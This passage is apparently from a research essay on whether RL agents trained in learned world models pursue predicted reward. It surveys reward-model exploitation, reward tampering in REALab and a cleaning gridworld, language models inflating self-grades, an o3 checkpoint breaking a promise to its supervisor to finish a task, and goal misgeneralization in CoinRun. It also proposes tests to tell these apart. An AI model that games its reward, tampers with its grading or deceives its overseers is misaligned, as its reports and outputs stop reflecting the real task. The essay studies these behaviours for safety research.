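The reward model's errors on expert demonstrations help explain why. It gave a reward to 5.3% of the clips in which the nut wasn't yet on the peg, but to only 0.6% of those in which it was. At those rates, a robot that keeps the nut off the peg collects about nine times as much reward per step as one that has finished. A policy in training can also find states that the model rewards far more often than the unfinished states in the demonstrations, even though the nut is still off the peg.

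The data the agent collected throughout training couldn't correct the error. In the door example, opening door B produced real rewards that contradicted the prediction. Here, the vision-language model was frozen and the environment gave no reward of its own, so every visit to an overrated state appeared to confirm that the state was good.

Gumbsch and colleagues changed the reward model's instructions without changing its weights. They gave a second vision-language model a few demonstrations and the reward model's mistakes, and it proposed a new description of success. The system kept a new description only if it scored better on the demonstrations, with avoiding false positives counting a hundred times as much as recognising real successes. The descriptions became much more specific, such as one that required the nut to be fully seated on the peg with no visible gap. Some were false, including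 one that called a blue stick red, but they still produced more accurate judgements.

For the nut task, the new description eliminated false positives on the demonstrations, and 14.9% of completed clips got a reward, up from 0.6%. In a task where a robot arm moves a can, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of real successes recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. In comparisons where the reward came only at the end of each episode, policies trained with the new descriptions generally did better, with success rates up to 40% higher on one set of simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate was about 20% higher than with the original description, and similar to the rate achieved by training on a hand-written test of where the lid was.

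A policy can learn from a reward model that misses 85% of completed clips, as long as the model occasionally rewards real success and rewards nothing else more. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, however, missing rewards left the policy stuck. The desk robot's problem was that the reward head repeatedly missed the same achievement.

### Success that happens only in the video

Two recent systems train robot policies inside video generated by a learned model. The policies take a camera image and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Both systems first train the policies to imitate human demonstrations, then train them further in the generated video, where a separate network estimates from the frames whether the robot has succeeded.

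In WoVR, the imagined robot arm could grasp an object that the real arm missed. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to errors that grow along a rollout and a policy that drifts away from the model's training data. The success classifier may label the predicted images correctly, in which case the main error is in the dynamics, as in the Doom experiment.

WoVR starts some imagined attempts near the policy's usual failures and updates the video model with recordings from the improved policy. It also makes the generated video more stable. The video model always receives the episode's first frame along with the most recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. Training adds noise to the recent frames so that the model learns to handle errors in the frames it generates.

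Jiang and colleagues tested the starting points and the update separately on two groups of simulated tasks, where the starting policy succeeded 50.0% of the time:

| Version of WoVR | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,500 recordings from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 recordings from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |
| As above, but every attempt starts at the beginning | 79.7% |

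A thousand more recordings from the old policy added 1.7 percentage points, but the same number from the improved policy added 6.7. This suggests that the model's most damaging errors were in situations that only the improved policy reached.

Jiang and colleagues also plotted success in the generated video against success in the actual test environment. Before the video model was updated, imagined success could keep rising while actual success lagged behind. After the update, the two agreed better. The earlier lag is more direct evidence of exploitation than a single gap at the end of training, because it shows the policy improving in the model without improving as much at the actual task. But even without the update, training raised the success rate from 50.0% to 75.8%, so false successes limited the gains from imagined training but didn't cancel them.

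Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, built on WoVR's video model but left out the update partway through. Their system adds a network that estimates how unreliable each eight-frame clip is. To train it, they generated clips from recorded actions and compared them with what the camera had really seen, using measures of appearance, depth, motion and image quality. During imagined training, the system reduces the reward for clips that look unreliable:

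$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, $H$ is the estimated unreliability, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers mostly used an $\alpha$ of 0.3.

The network was good at telling false clips from accurate ones. On 50 clips that people had checked, it gave a randomly chosen false clip a higher score than a randomly chosen accurate one about 94% of the time. The figure for a measure of image quality alone was 31%, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture was no sign that the events in it could really happen.

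The penalty is milder than it may appear. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, even a completely unreliable success keeps 70% of its reward, while an accurately predicted failure gets nothing. The policy update also compares each imagined attempt with others in the same group, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains one apparent success, which is false and has an $H$ of 0.8. Its reward falls from 1 to 0.76, but the average and the standard deviation shrink in the same proportion:

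$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.354} \approx \frac{0.76 - 0.095}{0.269} \approx 2.47$$

The update is therefore exactly as strong as it would have been without the penalty. The penalty matters only if the group contains other successes. If one of them is an accurate success with an $H$ of 0.1, it gets 1.86 and the false one gets 1.34, instead of 1.62 each. Training then reinforces the accurate success more strongly, but it still makes the false one more likely.

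This may partly explain why the results were mixed. After 200 training steps, the penalty had raised the success rate by 8.0 percentage points on one group of simulated tasks and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on a third. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the third group improved as well, by 2.2 points over training without the penalty.

The table gives overall success rates from both papers. The simulated tasks come from LIBERO, a standard robotics benchmark, and WMPO is an earlier method that also trains policies in generated video:

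| Test | Starting policy | WMPO | WoVR | HaWMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, LIBERO | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, Franka arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, Piper arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, LIBERO | 48.7% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 63.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, G1 robot | 67.5% | – | 72.5% | 80.0% |

The two LIBERO rows aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues used only three of the four groups of tasks and ran WoVR without its model update. In their real-robot tests, the starting policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and HaWMPO in 32, so the differences could easily be due to chance. WoVR's improvement on the Franka arm, from 46 to 72 successes in 90 trials, is more convincing.

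In every row, training in generated video improved on the starting policy. But in Jiang and colleagues' LIBERO results, WMPO made no difference on one group of long tasks, with 13.8% success before and after. WoVR reached 35.8% on the same tasks. Errors have the most time to accumulate in long tasks, so an unreliable model should do worst on them.

### Dreamer 4 in the real game

Dreamer 4 provides a good test of whether imagined training has to go wrong when the model can't be corrected, because it learned only from recordings. Hafner and colleagues ran it in the real Minecraft for 1,000 hour-long episodes, both before and after imagined training. These are the percentages of episodes in which it obtained each item:

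| Item | Before imagined training | After imagined training |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Cobblestone | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The agent also became faster. When it made an iron pickaxe, it took 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0. Its success with the easiest items fell slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. (The 0.4% for diamonds that Hafner and colleagues reported for DreamerV3 isn't directly comparable, because that agent learned by playing the game and had a direct readout of its inventory and simplified crafting controls.)

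A person attempting 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's dynamics were still far from perfect. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes become unclear or change into something else. In a game about collecting and crafting items, an imagined inventory that improves by itself would be an obvious error for training to exploit. On their project page, Hafner and colleagues write that the reward model accurately recognises success in imagined scenes too, and show examples from two tasks. Any remaining errors in the dynamics or the reward didn't stop training inside the model from improving play in the real game.

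The penalty for moving away from the players' behaviour may have helped. It adds this term to the actor's loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}\big], \qquad \beta = 0.3$$

Here $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ is the frozen policy that imitates the players, often called a behavioural prior, and $N$ is the number of imagined states. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the actor's action probabilities have moved from the prior's. It rises steeply when the actor favours actions that the prior almost never takes. Suppose the actor raises the probability of one action to 20% and scales the others down in proportion. If the prior gave that action 10%, the divergence is about 0.04. If the prior gave it 0.1%, the divergence is about 0.88, or 20 times as much. The actor can therefore shift between actions that players often took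 with little penalty, but an action they hardly ever took needs a strong and consistent advantage in imagination before the actor adopts it.

It's hard to say how much the penalty mattered, because Hafner and colleagues compare the agent before and after imagined training, but not with and without the penalty. Other features probably helped too, such as starting every rollout from a recorded situation and training the dynamics on an unbiased sample of play.

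### What a fall in real performance shows

A policy can do badly in the real environment without exploiting the model. The desk robot stopped after its first job because the reward head underrated the second. At the lowest temperature in Doom, the policy failed because it had learned nothing from the model. Exploitation requires the model to give a higher score to the worse of two policies, so researchers need evidence of both predicted and real scores, preferably for more than one policy.

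The nut task comes close to this. The expert demonstrations completed the task but got almost no reward, while the trained policy collected more and more reward without ever completing it. WoVR's curves are also good evidence, because imagined success kept rising when actual success did not. Researchers with this kind of evidence don't need to know how the policy works inside to conclude that training exploited the model or the reward.

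A lower success rate on real tasks doesn't show that a policy seeks predicted reward. A robot that closes its gripper slightly to the left of a real cup may be acting only out of habit, trying to raise the predicted reward, or trying to grasp the cup with a mistaken expectation of where the gripper will end up. Its success rate depends only on which movements it makes, so the rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

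The Doom policy shows that even a very simple policy can exploit a model. It had 1,088 weights and computed a single weighted sum. It couldn't predict the results of several movements and compare them, and nothing suggests that it represented its score as a goal. The evolutionary algorithm searched for weights by keeping those whose policies survived longest in the model, and some of those weights happened to make fireballs disappear.

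Good performance is just as ambiguous. Dreamer 4 would have improved at Minecraft whether its actor pursued predicted reward for its own sake or had merely acquired better habits.

Each of these studies changed part of training, such as the temperature, the timing of rewards, the description of success or the recordings, and then measured the resulting policy's performance. They provide strong evidence that predicted reward shapes what a policy learns, but none tested a trained policy in situations designed to distinguish habit from pursuit of predicted reward.

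## Experiments that separate reward from outcome

When predicted reward, observed reward and the intended outcome all favour the same action, a policy that pursues any one of them will take that action. To find out which one it pursues, researchers have to create a situation in which the three favour different actions. They also need to know what the policy practised during training, since its choice may be only a habit.

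Most experiments of this kind separate observed reward from the intended outcome by giving the agent a way to tamper.

### Agents that can reach their own reward signal

Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D world without such a channel. It stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can pick up and move. In one task, the designers wanted the agent to collect apples. An agent trained on the reward reading from the blocks ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. Moving the blocks changed the reading by far more than collecting apples did.

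Two other agents behaved differently in the same world. One learned by copying demonstrated actions. The demonstrations also reached the agent through an object it could move, but it left that object alone and collected apples. The other learned to take whichever action had the highest immediate rating. It collected apples until it was right next to a block, then picked up the block.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, explain the tampering and propose a remedy. Suppose a supervisor rates working at 1 and pressing a button at 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. An ordinary learner receives 1 after working and 10 after pressing, so it learns to press. The proposed agent draws two actions from its policy independently, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. If it presses the button,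 it receives 11 when it asks about working and 10 when it asks about pressing. If it works, it receives 1 or 0. Working always rates 1 higher, so training favours it. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

where $k$ is the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ is its honest rating and $c$ is the distortion that the other action causes. The distortion drops out because it doesn't depend on $k$ and the gradient term averages zero. In the REALab world, agents of this kind avoided tampering and still did well at the task. The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, which many real forms of tampering would not.

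A Dreamer actor lacks this protection, even though its imagined actions can't disturb a sensor. Once the reward head has learned to predict the distorted reward, the distortion depends on the action under evaluation, so it doesn't drop out.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reports an equally clear case, in which a simulated cleaning robot could either remove dirt or hide it from a sensor. A deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the value of each action, was trained on the sensor's reward. It earned nearly the maximum observed reward but never achieved the real objective. In both experiments, observed reward determined what the agents learned. But the agents had practised tampering throughout training, so a habit of carrying blocks or hiding dirt would explain their behaviour as well as a desire for reward would.

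### When tampering doesn't pay

*Satisfied, Not Solving* has a more dramatic headline result, but it is harder to interpret. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, it received an internal reward for relieving three simulated needs, which it could do by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The needs start at 0.5 each and grow over time. Their total drive $D$ is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75, and the internal reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate values cancel:

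$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1}) = D_0-D_T \le 0.75$$

In some runs, the agent could also take an action that reset all its needs to zero. Taking it tampers with the input to the reward but can't raise the total internal reward above 0.75. Agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with this action available and 71 of 80 without it. They solved a second task in 0 of 20 runs with it and 20 of 20 without it.

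The experiment used PPO, a model-free method with no world model or reward head, so it can't separate predicted reward from observed reward.

The result doesn't show a clear preference for observed reward over the task either, because solving the task would also have earned more observed reward. When the researcher replayed the trained policies, they earned a total discounted reward of about 0.7. The best solutions, which pressed the reset once or twice and then went to the goal, earned at least 1.46 on the same layouts. The agents therefore don't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which requires earning a lot of reward.

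Their policies were also close to random. At the slower rate of need growth, they pressed the reset on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on the training setting, whereas an agent choosing uniformly among the seven actions would have pressed it on 14%. The paper suggests, without testing it, that nearly random behaviour already collected most of the internal reward, which drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. In one of the settings, a penalty of 0.1 for each press was enough for all 20 runs to solve the task.

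An agent that stops doing its task when it can tamper may have failed to learn, so researchers need to check whether it gained any reward by tampering.

### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with Reinforce, the estimator that DreamerV3 uses for its actor. In one condition, the model answered a question, graded its answer from 0 to 1 and received the grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but its reward depended only on how its answer compared with the correct answer or a reference text. A control condition used this external reward without self-grading.

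When Llama graded its own summaries of news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was only about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Llama's average self-grade exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when it didn't. So more than half of the 0.92 gap may be overconfidence that Llama would have shown anyway.

The remaining results show that training reinforces tampering when tampering raises the reward, but this could happen without the model understanding what a reward is. Writing a high number earned a high reward, so Reinforce made high numbers more likely. The quality of the answer didn't affect the reward, so training didn't encourage the model to keep answering well. Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

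Tampering that took more initiative was rare in the 2024 Anthropic test that Turner cites, with 8 cases in about 33,000 trials.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes closer to testing what a model pursues. The researchers changed what a trained model believed about reward without rewarding it for acting on the belief. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

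A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not make the rate depend so strongly on this belief, and a model that followed the leadership's wishes would have changed in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model sensitive to what it believes is rewarded. The model does not meet Turner's standard for a reward optimizer, because it followed the grader's preferences without trying to influence the reward signal.

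These results only partly apply to a Dreamer actor. Højmark and colleagues count a policy as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader, reward signal or overseers and acts on its beliefs about them. o3 had learned about graders, rewards and overseers from text before its reinforcement learning began. An actor that starts with random weights and learns from images has no comparable concept, and no document can change its beliefs. It could still use information in its latent state about how much reward to expect in a situation, without representing where the reward comes from.

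The self-grading and REALab results need only a learning process that reinforces whatever scores highly, as imagined training does. The o3 result depends on beliefs about graders, so it gives little reason to expect a Dreamer actor to behave as o3 did.

### Pursuing neither reward nor the task

An actor may also pursue something that merely accompanied reward in training. The maze agent did this when it went to the corner instead of the cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports another example, from the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

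Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies. The reward came from the coin in both training and testing, so this isn't a case of tampering or of a badly chosen reward.

An agent that runs to the right will still collect many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained a similar agent, which got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude program that cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. The paper promotes a commercial method for fixing the problem, but this comparison doesn't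 depend on that method.

The original experiment also compared the actor with its critic. The critic gave its highest values to states just left of the end wall, even though the reward came from the coin, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall, and the actor kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. An actor that pursued the critic's value would have stopped there or gone back.

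This is direct evidence that an actor needn't pursue outcomes that get high value estimates from the critic that helped train it. It applies less strongly to Dreamer, because the CoinRun agents used PPO and learned from real rewards as well as the critic's estimates, while a Dreamer actor's training score consists entirely of network outputs. But a Dreamer actor doesn't use the critic at run time either.

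Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find coins anywhere. Imagined training wouldn't automatically vary the coin's position. If every recording shows the coin by the wall, a world model trained on those recordings is unlikely to place it elsewhere.

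In a Dreamer agent, the reward head could also misgeneralize, for example by predicting reward at the wall even when no coin is there. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner with a biased reward model and points out that better predictions of the dynamics could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the planner would pursue the wrong goal more competently. Training in imagination has the same problem, since accurate dynamics would give the actor better practice at reaching the wall.

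No published experiment seems to test what a Dreamer agent pursues when the coin is moved or when the agent can tamper with its reward.

### An accurate reward head and a failing actor

The closest evidence comes from a study of forgetting, *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026), which trained DreamerV3 agents on four small gridworld tasks, one after another, in three runs. The agents kept all their recordings, so the world model continued to learn from the old tasks and imagined rollouts could still start from them.

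By the end, the agents had largely lost the ability to do SimpleCrossing, a navigation task they had learned earlier. Their average returns on it were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, all below the pass mark of 0.6. But the reward head still distinguished success from other steps as well as before. The difference between its predictions for the two was 99%, 106% and 101% of its size when the agents first learned the task. The reward head also worked on recordings of the failing policy, where it predicted no false rewards. The critic's estimates for the old tasks also stayed high.

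So an agent can contain accurate predictions of reward without acting on them. A planner that searched the same world model should have kept more of its skill, because it would use those predictions for every decision. But this doesn't show what the actor was pursuing. It may have become unable to get through the level and not acquired a different goal, whereas the CoinRun agent competently went somewhere else.

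Nijjer then froze each world model and tried to restore the lost skill using imagined rollouts alone. The usual actor and critic training failed in all three runs, even after 20,000 updates. One agent's return reached 0.84 but fell back to 0.38, and another's collapsed to zero. Nijjer also generated imagined rollouts with the actor, scored them with the reward head and critic, and trained the actor to imitate the best quarter. This restored the skill in all three runs, within 2,000 to 7,500 updates.

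Both methods used the same world model and the same predicted rewards. An actor may therefore do badly even by the standard it is trained on, because the update fails to turn accurate scores into good behaviour. Nijjer suggests that an overoptimistic critic may be the cause, but hasn't tested this. It's also unclear how general the result is, since it comes from three runs on small gridworlds.

One of Nijjer's mistakes was close to a test of a planted error. In a level with lava, episodes lasted about ten steps but the imagined rollouts lasted fifteen, and an early version of the scoring kept counting predicted reward and value after the imagined episode had ended. As a result, the agent walked into lava in 10% to 38% of the rollouts that the actor imitated. Across the three runs, the agents passed this level in 27%, 19% and 42% of later evaluations. After Nijjer corrected the scoring, the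 pass rates were 95%, 100% and 67%.

In this example, a scoring error clearly changed a DreamerV3 agent's real behaviour. But the actor had trained on the wrongly scored rollouts, so the result shows only that the score shapes what the actor learns.

### Why editing the reward head isn't enough

Freezing a trained DreamerV3 actor and editing the reward head can't show whether the actor seeks predicted reward, because the agent doesn't use the reward head when it acts. If the head were edited to overrate some object, even an actor that pursued its own internal estimate of predicted reward would behave exactly as before, so unchanged behavior would not be evidence against reward seeking.

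If the researchers also resumed training the world model, behaviour could change, but the edited head might not be the cause. Like a frozen reward head, a frozen actor can't adjust when the meaning of the latent states shifts. In another of Nijjer's experiments, the actor stayed frozen while the world model continued to train, and returns on the old task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07. To attribute a change in behaviour to the edited head, researchers would need to compare it with the effect of the same amount of training with the original head.

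### A test for an actor trained in imagination

In a better test, researchers would introduce the error before the actor trains, then give the actor choices it has never practised. Dreamer is well suited to this because researchers can train its world model on recordings that they never use to start the actor's imagined rollouts.

Suppose the designers want a robot to collect gems. The practice rooms contain a gem, always against the right-hand wall, and a changing selection of other useful items that earn smaller rewards. Without this variety, the actor could simply memorise one object instead of learning a general estimate of predicted reward. The test rooms contain a switch, a statue, a vase and a gem that is away from the right-hand wall. The gem's sensor is visibly unplugged, so collecting the gem earns no reward, while the switch sends a reward of 1 directly to the agent.

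The researchers first record a simple scripted program visiting everything in both kinds of room. In the recordings from the test rooms, they change the reward for the statue from 0 to 1 and the reward for the switch from 1 to 0. They train the world model on all the recordings and freeze it. The actor and critic then train on imagined rollouts that start only in practice rooms. Finally, the researchers freeze the actor and put it in the real test rooms, where it has time to reach one place per episode:

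| Place | Intended outcome | Observed reward | Predicted reward | What choosing it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statue | 0 | 0 | 1 | Pursuit of predicted reward |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | Pursuit of observed reward |
| Gem | 1 | 0 | 0 | Pursuit of the intended outcome |
| Right-hand wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | Goal misgeneralization |
| Vase | 0 | 0 | 0 | None of these |

The actor might go to the statue just because it looks like something from the practice rooms. To rule this out, the researchers could change the vase's recorded reward instead of the statue's for half of the agents. An actor that pursues predicted reward should prefer whichever object its own world model overrates. If the changed rewards had no effect on the agents' choices, the chance that 15 or more of 20 agents would choose the object their own model overrates would be about 2%.

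This works only if the changed labels affect the latent state as well as the reward head. If only the head's weights differed, and its outputs in the practice rooms stayed the same, the actor would receive the same training and couldn't respond to the error. Since reward gradients matter little to DreamerV3's performance, the effect on the latent state may be weak. The researchers should check whether a small network can identify from the latent state which object's reward the model overestimates while the agent is still approaching it. They should also run a planner on the same world model. If the planner goes to the statue and the actor doesn't, the planted error works but the actor isn't following it, though the actor might just be unable to estimate predicted reward in a new room.

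A preference for the gem would be somewhat ambiguous, because the actor might be following the gem's appearance. Adding a worthless replica that the world model can distinguish from a real gem would help settle this. A preference for the switch would be surprising, because the actor couldn't have learned from the altered recordings that the switch gives reward.

To test the effect of observed reward, the researchers would vary whether data collection continues. All the agents would practise in imagined test rooms and resume training their world models. Half would use only the altered recordings, while the rest would also play in the real rooms and add unaltered ones. The first group should learn to go to the statue. The second should go there at first, get no reward, and eventually settle on the switch once they have found it. As Kumar and colleagues point out, learning only from data collected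 beforehand leaves little or no opportunity to tamper. This stage would show which signal steers training, but not what the actors pursue, because by then they would have practised the choices.

The researchers could then train new agents whose world models learn from accurate recordings of the test rooms, including the switch, while their actors again practise only in the practice rooms. The predicted reward is now 1 for the switch and 0 for the statue. If actors went to the statue in the first experiment and to the switch in this one, they would be following predicted reward to places they had never practised reaching. By going to the switch, they would also be choosing to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task for no reward, as in Turner's definition.

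Even then, an actor might use predicted reward to find gems. The researchers could add a visible gem counter and let the actor practise with boxes that are sometimes empty, so that it learns to leave a box when the counter doesn't rise. They would then let it stay at the statue for a whole episode, with a predicted reward of 1 for every touch. An actor looking for gems should leave after a few touches. If it kept touching the statue while the counter stayed at zero, that would be much better evidence that it pursues predicted reward for its own sake.
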